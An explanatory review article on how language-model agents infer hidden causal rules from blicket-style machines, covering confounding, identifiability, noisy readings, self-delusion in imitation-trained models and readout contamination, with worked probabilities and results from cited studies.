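# Can language-model agents infer hidden causal rules from partial, noisy and self-interfered observations?

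## What does it mean to infer a hidden rule from flawed observations?

Causal inference means working out what causes what by observing and experimenting. Developmental psychologists study it with a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. Gopnik and Sobel (2000), in *Detecting blickets*, built one that also played music, called the objects that set it off "blickets", and asked children aged two to four which objects were blickets. Researchers now give similar problems to AI agents built on language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agent has to find out for itself how the machine works, and in the harder versions the evidence has gaps and errors, some of which the agent causes.

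Suppose for now that there are two objects, A and B, and only two possible rules. Either object alone lights the machine under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires both. There are four combinations to try: neither object, A alone, B alone, and both together.

| On the machine | Light, if either object is enough | Light, if the machine needs both |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | off | off |
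| A alone | on | off |
| B alone | on | off |
| A and B | on | on |

Putting either A or B on alone is enough to identify the rule in a single test. Putting both on together doesn't help, however many times the learner repeats the test, because the light comes on under either rule.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the machine into a text game for agents. They scored each test by how much it reduces the entropy of the learner's beliefs, a measure of uncertainty in bits. When two rules are equally likely, the learner has one bit of uncertainty. Testing A alone removes that bit, while testing the pair removes none of it.

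The value of a test depends on which rules the learner considers possible, though. If the learner does not know whether A and B matter at all, there are five possible machines: one that never lights, one that needs only A, one that needs only B, one that needs either, and one that needs both. Testing the pair is now informative, since a dark machine would show that it never lights. If the five are equally likely, testing the pair removes about 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average, while testing A alone removes about 0.97. A sensible learner tries A, then B, and tries the pair only if the machine stayed dark both times. The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of objects. GX-Chen and colleagues count 2^(N+1) for N objects, one for each pairing of a set of blickets with a rule, which makes 32 for four objects and 512 for eight.

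### Agents, harnesses and causal models

A language model takes in text and puts out text. On its own it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory of the previous one, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. To work the machine it needs software that gives it the instructions, carries out the move it picked, returns the reading and calls it again. That software is the harness, and a model running in such a loop is an agent. (Some writers say "scaffold" for all or part of the harness. Usage has not settled.)

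The harness affects the result. In the text game, each move puts one object on the machine or takes one off, and the harness gives the model a record of all its earlier moves and readings. If the harness dropped half of that record, the same model would look like a much worse investigator. The AI company Anthropic makes the general point in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent tests the model and the harness together.

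The agent is trying to find the hidden rule, the mechanism that produces the readings and that nobody has described to it. A structural causal model is the usual way to write down such a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this model as a set of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on its immediate causes. For the machine, let A and B equal 1 when the corresponding object is on and 0 when it is off, and let L equal 1 when the light is on. The disjunctive rule is then L = max(A, B), and the conjunctive rule is L = A × B.

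One can also draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Both rules give the same graph, with arrows from A to L and from B to L. The graph contains less information than the equations, so an agent that has discovered that both objects affect the light knows the graph but may still have the wrong rule.

### Watching and intervening

A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to separate correlation from causation, and it also illustrates the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. Intervening means setting the variable directly, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other equation in the model unchanged. In the standard notation,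 P(L | A = 1) is the probability of light given that one sees A on the machine, and P(L | do(A = 1)) is the probability of light given that one puts A there.

These two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose A has no effect on the light. Someone else operates the machine, using a hidden switch to turn on the light and putting A on the machine whenever the switch is on. An onlooker sees the light on every time A is on the machine, so P(L | A = 1) is 1. But if an agent puts A on the machine by itself while the switch is off, the light stays off. The operator's choice is a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause that makes two variables move together.

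More observations do not fix this. Lange and Kording (2025) work through the linear case in *Causality in the human niche*. If y depends on x with strength β and on an unseen z with strength δ, regressing y on x alone gives, on average, β plus δ times the slope of z on x. A larger sample makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the extra term. Acting on x can remove it, provided that the action is independent of the other causes of y. If an experimenter instead sets a barometer needle to match the air pressure, the needle will still predict storms even though it does not cause them.

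Acting also lets a learner choose the next test, which is a separate advantage. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) isolates this advantage by having some people pick their own tests on a blicket-style machine while each of the others watched a paired participant's tests and results. The watchers saw the same interventions but did not choose them.

### Partial, noisy and self-interfered evidence

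So far every reading has been correct and the machine has behaved the same way throughout. Real evidence is seldom so kind.

Evidence is partial when the agent does not see some of the variables or some of the cases. The operator's switch was an unseen variable. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) created another kind of gap by changing the machine's rule partway through the experiment, without saying in the instructions that it could change. An agent that lumps the early and late readings together will find no single rule that fits them.

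A different problem is selection bias, a misleading pattern that arises because one sees only some of the cases. Suppose an experimenter tosses one coin to decide whether A goes on the machine and another to decide about B, so the two placements are independent. The rule is disjunctive, meaning the light comes on if A, B or both are on the machine, and the logbook contains only the trials in which it came on. In those trials, B is always present when A is absent, but only half the time when A is present, so a reader would think that B is less likely to appear when A does. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives a medical example. Ear infections and throat infections may be unrelated in the general population, but among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, someone without one is more likely to have the other, because patients usually come with some such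 complaint. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* stresses that guarding against confounders does not prevent selection bias.

Noisy evidence contains wrong readings. If the agent misreads the light one time in ten, a dark reading with A alone is nine times as likely under the conjunctive rule as under the disjunctive one. Without noise, the same reading would rule out the disjunctive rule. The machine itself can also be unreliable, as in a version from Alderete and colleagues where the right objects light it only with some probability. Noise is loosely connected to unseen variables. Lange and Kording point out that an unseen influence on one variable can look like noise, whereas an unseen influence on two or more is a hidden confounder and a much bigger problem.

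Self-interfered evidence is evidence that the agent's own actions have distorted. Suppose the lamp keeps glowing for a minute after whatever lit it is removed. The agent tests A and B together, takes B off, sees the light still on, and concludes that A is enough. If it always tests in that order, it will get the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the test makes that answer look more reliable. *Causation and Manipulability* describes a medical case in which a drug does nothing, but patients recover faster because they were given a treatment (the placebo effect). The experimenter's intervention affected the outcome, but not through the drug. Self-interference poses a problem that the other flaws don't, because intervening is also the standard way to deal with hidden confounders.

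These problems matter most when agents do scientific work. GX-Chen and colleagues mention agents that already help design antibody fragments and take machine-learning papers from experiment to write-up. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that selection bias, measurement error and hidden confounders are widespread in real discovery, and that earlier benchmarks for AI scientists did not explicitly include them. An agent searching hospital records, for instance, will face the clinic problem on a large scale. Samples of hospital patients can show negative associations between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes this distortion as known for decades. An agent that mistakes such an association for a causal mechanism may recommend a treatment that does nothing.

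### What a study can score

When researchers report that an agent "solved" a hidden-rule task, they may have measured whether it predicted the next outcome, reached a goal, stated the rule, or held its conclusion with a confidence that fits the evidence. Even the two-object machine shows that an agent can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

Suppose the goal is to turn on the light. An agent that puts both objects on the machine succeeds at once under either rule, without needing to know which one is true. Another agent may work out that it needs both objects but run out of moves before it can use them. Checking whether an agent reached the goal is comparatively easy, because one can look at the state of the world and ignore the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the evaluator checks whether the reservation exists in the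 database.

Prediction requires more, though how much more depends on the questions. The two rules agree in two of the table's four rows, the empty machine and the full one. An agent with the wrong rule therefore gets half of the rows right, and it gets a perfect score if the questions involve only those two. It could also get all four right by remembering what it saw, without any rule, though memory is less useful with ten objects, which have 1,024 combinations. People have long forecast the weather from a red sky at night, as Lange and Kording note, and they can do so without knowing why it works.

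Knowing the mechanism also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Suppose a machine needs both objects to light, and even then lights only half the time. An agent that has fully worked out this rule still can't do better than a coin toss at predicting whether the machine will light when both objects are on.

Mechanism recovery is how closely the rule an agent states matches the true rule, so scoring it requires asking the agent for the rule. Many blicket studies don't ask. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) left the question out because young children have trouble answering it meaningfully. The text game likewise ends with a quiz on which objects are blickets. But in the two-object machine, A and B are both blickets under either rule, so an agent with the wrong rule can get full marks on the quiz. In *Towards Understanding How Machines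 Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) tried a variant that rewards an agent for telling the two types of rule apart. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) has the model state both the blickets and the rule at every guess.

The rule also needs careful wording, because "conjunctive" has been defined in two ways. Kosoy and colleagues use it for a machine that lights up when at least two blickets are on it, while GX-Chen and colleagues use it for one that needs all of them. These rules are the same when there are two blickets but differ when there are three, so a grader using one could mark down an agent that correctly describes the other.

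An agent's confidence also matters, because it can name the right rule without enough evidence. Suppose an agent makes a single test with both objects on, sees the light, and announces that the machine needs both. If the rule is in fact conjunctive, the agent gets full marks for mechanism recovery, but only by luck, because the light would also have come on if either object alone were enough. This is premature commitment, which means settling on a hypothesis before checking it against the available evidence or running the tests that would decide it. A study can detect this by asking for a probability along with the rule and checking, over many machines, whether rules the agent holds at 80 percent turn out to be true about 80 percent of the time. It can also look at what the agent does next. After that one test, an agent that started with no preference should still consider the two rules equally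 likely, and should take one object off to decide between them.

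## How much can any learner infer from partial and noisy evidence?

Some features of a hidden rule can't be determined however much evidence a learner collects. Statisticians call a feature identifiable if the evidence and the learner's assumptions together allow only one answer. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) describes two worlds that differ in which variable is the cause. In the first, X = U and Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)V, where U and V are independent noise. In the second, Y = U and X = ρY + √(1 − ρ²)V. If U and V are standard normal, X and Y have the same joint distribution in both worlds, with correlation ρ. A learner that only observes can't tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X, however much computing power it has.

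### Three lamps with hidden wiring

Suppose hidden wires connect three lamps, X, Y and Z. A lamp with an incoming wire matches the lamp at the other end 90 percent of the time, and a lamp without one is on at random half the time. The wiring could be a chain (X → Y → Z), the reverse chain (X ← Y ← Z) or a fork (X ← Y → Z). An onlooker would see the same statistics in all three cases. Y agrees with each of the other lamps 90 percent of the time, X and Z agree 82 percent of the time, and someone who knows the state of Y learns nothing more about Z from X. Graphs that imply the same pattern of independence are called Markov equivalent, and observation alone cannot distinguish them without further assumptions.

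Observation can rule out some causal structures. If X and Z both feed into Y, a pattern known as a collider, then X and Z are independent until one takes Y into account. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) describes the PC algorithm, a standard method that uses such patterns of independence. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever the two are independent, given some set of the others. It then directs the links that form colliders, along with any others whose direction follows from those. Observation cannot settle the direction of the remaining links. The method assumes faithfulness, which means that no independence is a coincidence. If X raised Z directly and lowered it by the same amount through Y, X and Z would look independent and the algorithm would wrongly delete the link between them.

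Intervening settles the matter for the lamps. Suppose the learner forces Y on:

| Wiring | X is on | Z is on |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 50% of the time | 90% |
| X ← Y ← Z | 90% | 50% |
| X ← Y → Z | 90% | 90% |

Forcing X on would be a worse choice, because it affects Z only in the chain and so can't distinguish the reverse chain from the fork. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives general bounds on how many experiments a learner may need. With N variables, the bound is N − 1 if each experiment randomizes at most one variable, and log₂(N) + 1 if it can randomize any number at once. For eight lamps, that is seven experiments or four. These counts assume no unobserved variables, selection bias or feedback loops.

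Hidden confounders weaken the conclusions a learner can draw from observation. Without them, the collider pattern shows that X and Z both cause Y. But the same pattern appears if one unseen variable drives X and Y, another drives Y and Z, and none of X, Y and Z causes another. A learner who only observes can then conclude only that Y causes neither X nor Z. Forcing X on and watching Y would show whether X causes Y.

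A learner may not need to identify the whole graph. A learner that only needs to turn Z on can force Y on, which works equally well in the chain and the fork. Lange and Kording argue that in complex worlds researchers should worry less about guaranteeing identifiability and more about finding models good enough to act on.

### The price of a misreading

Noise is often easier to deal with, because repetition can overcome it. Suppose the learner using the two-object machine misreads the light with probability 0.2, independently each time, and the "either" and "both" rules start out equally likely. The learner puts A on alone and reads "lit", which has probability 0.8 under the "either" rule and 0.2 under the "both" rule. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "either" rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If the learner repeats the test and reads "dark", the probability returns to 0.5.

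Each lit reading multiplies the odds by four, and each dark one divides them by four, so only the difference between the two counts matters. A lead of two lit readings gives the "either" rule a probability of 0.941, a lead of three gives 0.985, and a lead of four gives 0.996, so the learner needs a lead of four to pass 0.99. A learner who stops after the first reading will choose the wrong rule one time in five. Waiting until either side is four ahead reduces that to about once in 257 runs and takes about 6.6 tests on average.

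Testing A and B together still doesn't help, because a lit reading has probability 0.8 whichever rule is true.

If the learner doesn't know the noise rate, the lead of lit readings over dark ones no longer determines the probability of the "either" rule. Suppose the rate is either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal probability. The average is still 0.2, so one lit reading for A alone still gives the rule a probability of 0.8. But a lead of four can now give different probabilities. Four lit readings and no dark ones give 0.985, while eight lit and four dark give only 0.923, because so many contradictions make the higher noise rate more likely.

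The pair test now helps the learner judge how reliable the readings are. Under both rules the machine should light, so every dark reading must be an error. Suppose the learner has four lit readings for A alone, then tests the pair ten times. If all ten readings are lit, the noise rate is probably low, and the probability of the "either" rule rises from 0.985 to 0.9996. If four of the ten are dark, that probability falls to 0.924.

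A learner who knows nothing about the noise rate is worse off, because testing A alone can't distinguish an "either" machine from a "both" machine. An "either" machine misread 20 percent of the time gives the same readings for A as a "both" machine misread 80 percent of the time. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the learner's probability for each machine stays at 0.5 no matter how many times it tests A. The learner has to test the pair or the empty machine to find out whether the readings are mostly right.

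All these figures assume independent errors, so they don't cover a misreading that the agent's own actions cause every time.

### Can a model learn about causes from passive data?

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, without acting on anything. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that models trained this way fundamentally cannot do causal discovery, because fine-tuning, preference training and learning from examples in a prompt all produce predictors that cannot distinguish causal graphs with similar observational data.

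Their theorem concerns a predictor that scores a text with a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. Let B be the maximum norm of the weight vector and κ the maximum norm of the feature vector. If the feature vectors of two answers have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, where 1 means they point in the same direction, their scores differ by at most Bκ√(2δ). For example, if Bκ = 1 and the similarity is 0.99, the gap is at most 0.14. The input lists a statistical relation for every pair of variables, so its length grows with the square of the number of variables. The right and wrong answers still differ by only a few words, so the possible gap shrinks as the graphs grow.

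The key assumption is that the features stay fixed, as they do in what theorists call the lazy regime, where training changes a network too little for it to learn new ones. Roy and Parbhoo do not show that large language models work this way, and they leave open whether learning new features would remove the obstacle. The theorem would apply equally to two long texts that differ in one digit and need opposite answers to an arithmetic question, because nothing in it is specific to causes. The proof also needs the two feature lists to have the same overall size, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

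They also describe the chain and the fork in their main example as not Markov equivalent, but the lamps show that they are. No predictor could use observations to distinguish the two, so their example illustrates a limit of the data rather than one specific to language models.

Experiments give the strong claim little support. In the Corr2Cause test, a model reads a list of correlations among up to six variables and decides whether a causal claim must follow from them. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 29.1 out of 100 for GPT-4 (a 2023 model) and 20.4 for random guessing. Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 66.3 with a single prompt describing the PC algorithm and 83.8 when they split the algorithm into four prompts. The graphs are too small to refute a bound that tightens with size, but language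 models can clearly do better on this test than GPT-4 did.

Roy and Parbhoo found that accuracy fell steeply on larger graphs. RoBERTa-Large, a small, older model they fine-tuned, scored 69.7 percent on graphs with 7 to 10 variables and 35.1 percent on graphs with 21 to 24. However, the correct answer to every test question was "no", so always answering "no" would have scored 100 percent.

Their proposed remedy is to ask a model simple questions, such as whether one variable would change if somebody set another. A separate program then updates the probability of each candidate graph, using the same arithmetic as the misread machine with an error rate of 0.1. On Corr2Cause this raised the score of GLM-5.1, tested in 2026, from 34.2 to 93.2. But nobody sets any variable. The answers come from the same model reading the same list of correlations, so the method must be drawing on information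 that was already there. (Their guarantee for the method is also too strong. For eight graphs and an error rate of 0.01 it promises the right graph after one question with probability at least 0.92, and one yes-or-no answer cannot single out one graph in eight.)

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They point out that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". A scientific paper reports the results of an intervention, and those results are still experimental data when someone else reads them. A learner could pick up a general strategy from many such reports, which is to run experiments first and then use the results to reach a goal.

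To test this, the researchers trained a small network to imitate an expert on systems of five variables, A to E. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, then chose the best action to maximize a given variable. In all the training systems, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then let the network act on its own in systems where D lay on the strongest path to E. It came close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules based on correlations or on repeating the most successful earlier action. To do this, the network had to intervene during the test rather than only observe.

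Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples covering two of these features, Chinchilla could handle the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. These problems are small and simple, and the researchers say that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners and that active learning can be much more effective.

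The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. No learner can tell from observational data alone which of several equivalent graphs is true. The small networks in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) learned the pattern of dependence that a hidden common cause produces, which is consistent with this limit because observation can supply such a pattern. But ordinary text contains much more than observations. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes that scientific writing is full of statements about what happens when someone holds a variable fixed, and that models absorb these without doing any experiments. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and compares training on text from many contexts to an experimenter varying one circumstance at a time. The comparison is loose, since a model in training doesn't choose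 which circumstance varies. But if nobody has written about a machine's rule, the agent has to run its own tests.

### Does competence require a model of the world?

Another line of theory uses an agent's abilities to infer what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* (first released as *General agents need world models*) that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world responds to its actions.

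The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. It also assumes that the agent sees the state fully, makes no random choices, and achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. Anyone who can query such an agent can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06.

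The proof relies on the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.8 each time the agent presses a button. The agent must commit to one of two goals for the next 100 presses: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so its choice switches from the second to the first as k rises past about 80. An observer can work out the probability from that switching point, whether or not the agent could state it.

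The theorem does not apply to an agent that optimizes only for the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be perfect at every immediate goal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Even a fully competent long-term planner may not have learned the causal graph. Its model covers the effects of its actions, but if X and Y change together, almost any such model is consistent with both X causing Y and Y causing X. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, so it can't be applied to a particular language-model agent until somebody measures how well that agent reaches long-term goals.

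The theorem as stated does not cover partly observed worlds, and Richens and colleagues left that case open. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to such worlds and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes acknowledges that the goals refer to the true hidden states, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing it has done so. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent that always sees the same thing can perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind it.

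Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a weaker result that does hold for goals about observations. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so success doesn't show that an agent has found the true one. But a successful agent's memory must distinguish any two histories that call for opposite, confident predictions. Suppose the machine's misreading rate is 0.2 and the agent has to bet on whether the next reading for A alone will be lit. If it remembers whether its past tests favored "either" or "both", it can win up to 80 percent of its bets. If it forgets, and the two rules come up equally often, it wins half, which is 37.5 percent fewer than the best possible.

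Simple bets reveal only which side of 50 percent the agent favors. Nayebi shows that offering the same bet at many different odds recovers the probability itself. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) shows that when an agent sees only its own history, it must store in memory whatever it knows about the particular world it is in. For a language model that doesn't retrain as it works, that memory is mostly the record that the harness keeps.

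## How can an agent's own actions mislead it?

An agent's own actions can mislead it in three ways, which need different remedies. First, the agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the world, as if someone better informed had made it. Second, its action can change what it is measuring or the instrument it is using, as in the earlier example of the lamp that keeps glowing. Third, the agent sees only the results of what it tries, so its choices determine which cases it learns from.

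### Taking a choice as evidence

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. A model has learned from the records of experts who had inside information and picked the right box 90 percent of the time. The model has to play without that information and picks box 1.

If an expert picks box 1, an onlooker should be 90 percent confident that the prize is there. The model has learned this pattern from the records. If it interprets its own pick the same way, it becomes 90 percent confident that the prize is in a box it chose at random. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their version, the experts are always right, so the model becomes certain that its pick is right.

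Let θ be the location of the prize, a the pick, and o the reading that comes after it. The two ways of updating are:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The two calculations differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert would make this pick if the prize were at θ. The factor applies when an expert picks, but not when the model does, because the model's pick did not depend on where the prize was. The model should treat its own pick as an intervention and leave the factor out, which keeps the probability at 0.5.

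Suppose the model gets a reading of "no prize" from box 1, and such readings are right 80 percent of the time. If the model counts the pick as evidence, the probability that box 1 holds the prize is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69. If it leaves the pick out, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.20.

| | Pick treated as evidence | Pick treated as an intervention |
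|---|---|---|
| Probability of box 1 after the pick | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Probability of box 1 after "no prize" | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Chance of picking box 1 again | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The last row assumes that the model imitates the experts by choosing each box as often as it predicts an expert would. The deluded model will probably return to the box that just gave a bad result.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer game with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The experts pull the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If a model counts its own pulls as evidence, each pull of an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best arm, relative to any other, by six. Getting no payout divides those odds by only three, so they double with each losing pull.

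In one of three 20-round runs, the deluded model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, though it won only five rounds. In another it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs.

The error disappears if the model has all the information the experts had, because its pick then adds none. It also disappears if the experts had no more information than the model, since their picks would not depend on where the prize was. The error is small when the readings are very informative. If "no prize" were right 99 percent of the time, the two probabilities would be 0.08 and 0.01, and either model would switch boxes.

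The correction depends on knowing what causes what. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the model picked, the pick would determine the location, and the model would be right to infer the location from its pick.

### Retraining on one's own actions

As one remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose actions during training and then having an informed expert reveal the right ones. Because the model chooses without knowing the answer, its actions carry no information about it, and the model learns to ignore them. This method requires an expert during training, and they left open how to achieve the same result with recordings alone.

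Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) showed in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a model can also improve by retraining on its own games. They argue that a larger model or more recordings of the same kind would not help, because even a perfect predictor of the experts would make the mistake.

The test was a padlock with 15 switches, which a player flips one at a time until they match a secret code. Ten of the code's settings were the same in every game and five varied. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, was trained on recordings of experts who always knew the whole code. It could learn the ten fixed settings from these recordings but had to guess the other five. It had also learned that the padlock opens once a player has finished with those five switches, so it predicted that its guesses would open the padlock.

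The researchers measured the gap between the model's predictions of success and the true outcomes, with zero meaning no gap. Retraining on the model's own games, with the failures labeled as failures, cut this measure from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still didn't know the code, and its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which a model treats its own choice as evidence about what kind of player it is. In a card game with three turns, a player who chooses diamonds every time always wins, one who starts with a heart wins half the time, and everyone else loses. When players choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model that imitates winners will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it would have followed a first diamond with two more and won. An agent with this flaw might avoid an experiment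 that is useful only if the next two are also well chosen.

### Do language models make this mistake?

The argument also applies to text, because a language model takes its own earlier words as input. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Because people who named an author in the training text usually knew the answer, the model may then continue as if its guess were correct. But chat models are also trained on their own outputs, which may reduce the problem, and Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models.

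Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a closely related test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model from 2025, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then let it answer again, with its first answer either visible or hidden, and in some versions with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first one was hidden, and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

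Kumaran and colleagues attribute this effect to a tendency toward self-consistency, not self-delusion. It resembles self-delusion because seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city. But the effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Self-delusion does not easily explain this, because a model that mistakes its own words for those of an informed person should also be swayed by an answer it thinks came from someone else. The researchers tested question answering, so it is unclear how much the effect matters for an agent that can run another experiment.

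A model's record of earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models that reasoned step by step before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

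Sinha and colleagues noticed that these reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped the models that did not reason first. An agent looking for a hidden rule needs its history, which contains its evidence, but a harness could keep the readings and drop the agent's earlier conclusions.

### When the action changes the reading

A harness can label which lines in the record are the agent's moves and which are readings, but these labels don't show how much the agent's moves affected each reading.

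Suppose an agent measures the temperature of a small water sample with a probe that warms the water by half a degree each time. When the agent takes a reading every minute, the water warms by half a degree a minute, and the agent concludes that the sample produces heat. If the agent measures every five minutes instead, and the sample loses no heat, the water warms by only a tenth of a degree a minute. The warming depends on the number of readings rather than on time, so the probe must be the cause.

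Biologists call the animal version of this the reafference problem. Reafference is sensory input that an animal causes by moving, and exafference is input from changes in the outside world. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) explains that sense organs can't distinguish the two. When a person's eyes move, the image on the retina shifts much as it would if the room had moved, but the person sees the room as still.

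In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt investigated how flies distinguish motion they cause from motion in their surroundings. A fly that sees its surroundings slide to the right turns right to follow them. When the fly turns left on its own, its surroundings also slide right across its eyes, yet the reflex does not pull it back. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction of the motion it saw. Once the fly started to move, it kept going in circles, which would not have happened if flies simply switched off the reflex while moving. They concluded that the fly's nervous system uses a copy of the movement command to cancel the motion it expects to see. With the head reversed, the copy added to the apparent motion instead.

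People seem to do something similar when they speak. The hearing areas of the brain respond less to a person's own voice than to a recording of it, according to *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026). This reduction does not occur if an experimenter distorts the voice as the person speaks, so the brain must be predicting what the voice will sound like, not just registering that the person is speaking.

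An agent would be wrong to cancel out every effect of its own actions. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* stresses that an animal's own actions are central to how it perceives. Some African electric fish emit pulses and locate objects by how the objects distort them, but the same pulses are noise when the fish is trying to sense its neighbors. Similarly, an experimenting agent wants to see how its action affected the machine, but not how it affected the thermometer. To remove only the unwanted effect, it needs some idea of how its action affects each.

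Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues write in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) that mechanisms like these are not currently central to AI development, and leave open whether AI systems need them.

### Mistaking the gauge for the tank

Suppose an agent turns a knob, and the water level in a tank and the needle on a gauge rise together. The knob may fill the tank, which moves the needle, or it may move the needle, which makes a controller fill the tank to match. Both produce the same readings. The agent can tell which is true by holding the needle still and turning the knob, because the water will rise only if the knob acts on the tank directly.

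*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "readout contamination" for the mistake of recording a synchronized sensor as the thing an action directly changes. This resembles a disturbed measurement, but the action need not have distorted the sensor, which can be perfectly accurate.

One proposed remedy is an evidence gate, a set of checks that a candidate rule must pass before it enters the agent's memory. The effect must follow the action more often than it follows a reference action in the same situation. One delay between action and effect must fit clearly better than the alternatives. The rule's target can't be a known or suspected sensor unless an intervention has separated the sensor from what it tracks. If the rule depends on a hidden condition, the agent must compare trials where it tried to create that condition with matched trials where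 it did not, and must rule out visible conditions as the explanation for the difference.

The researchers tested the gate in simulated worlds with noise, sensors and effects that occur only under hidden conditions. The main score was the F1 for matching actions to the variables they directly change. A program with the gate scored 0.79. A neural network trained to predict the next state did so correctly 90.5 percent of the time, but the rules the researchers extracted from it scored only 0.24. A simpler rule-finding program scored 0.65, which rose to 0.79 when the researchers specified which variables were sensors. Readout contamination therefore caused much of the simpler program's error, though the program still reported about six false hidden conditions per run.

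The researchers also ran an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, three times with 100 steps per run. Qwen chose the actions, and the surrounding software decided which rules to store.

| Setup | F1 | False links | False links to sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no gate | 0.20 | 92.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen with a causal prompt, no gate | 0.16 | 82.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen, gate with context search | 0.68 | 6.0 | 0 |
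| Qwen, gate with control planner | 0.73 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Context search without Qwen | 0.68 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Control planner without Qwen | 0.70 | 5.7 | 0 |

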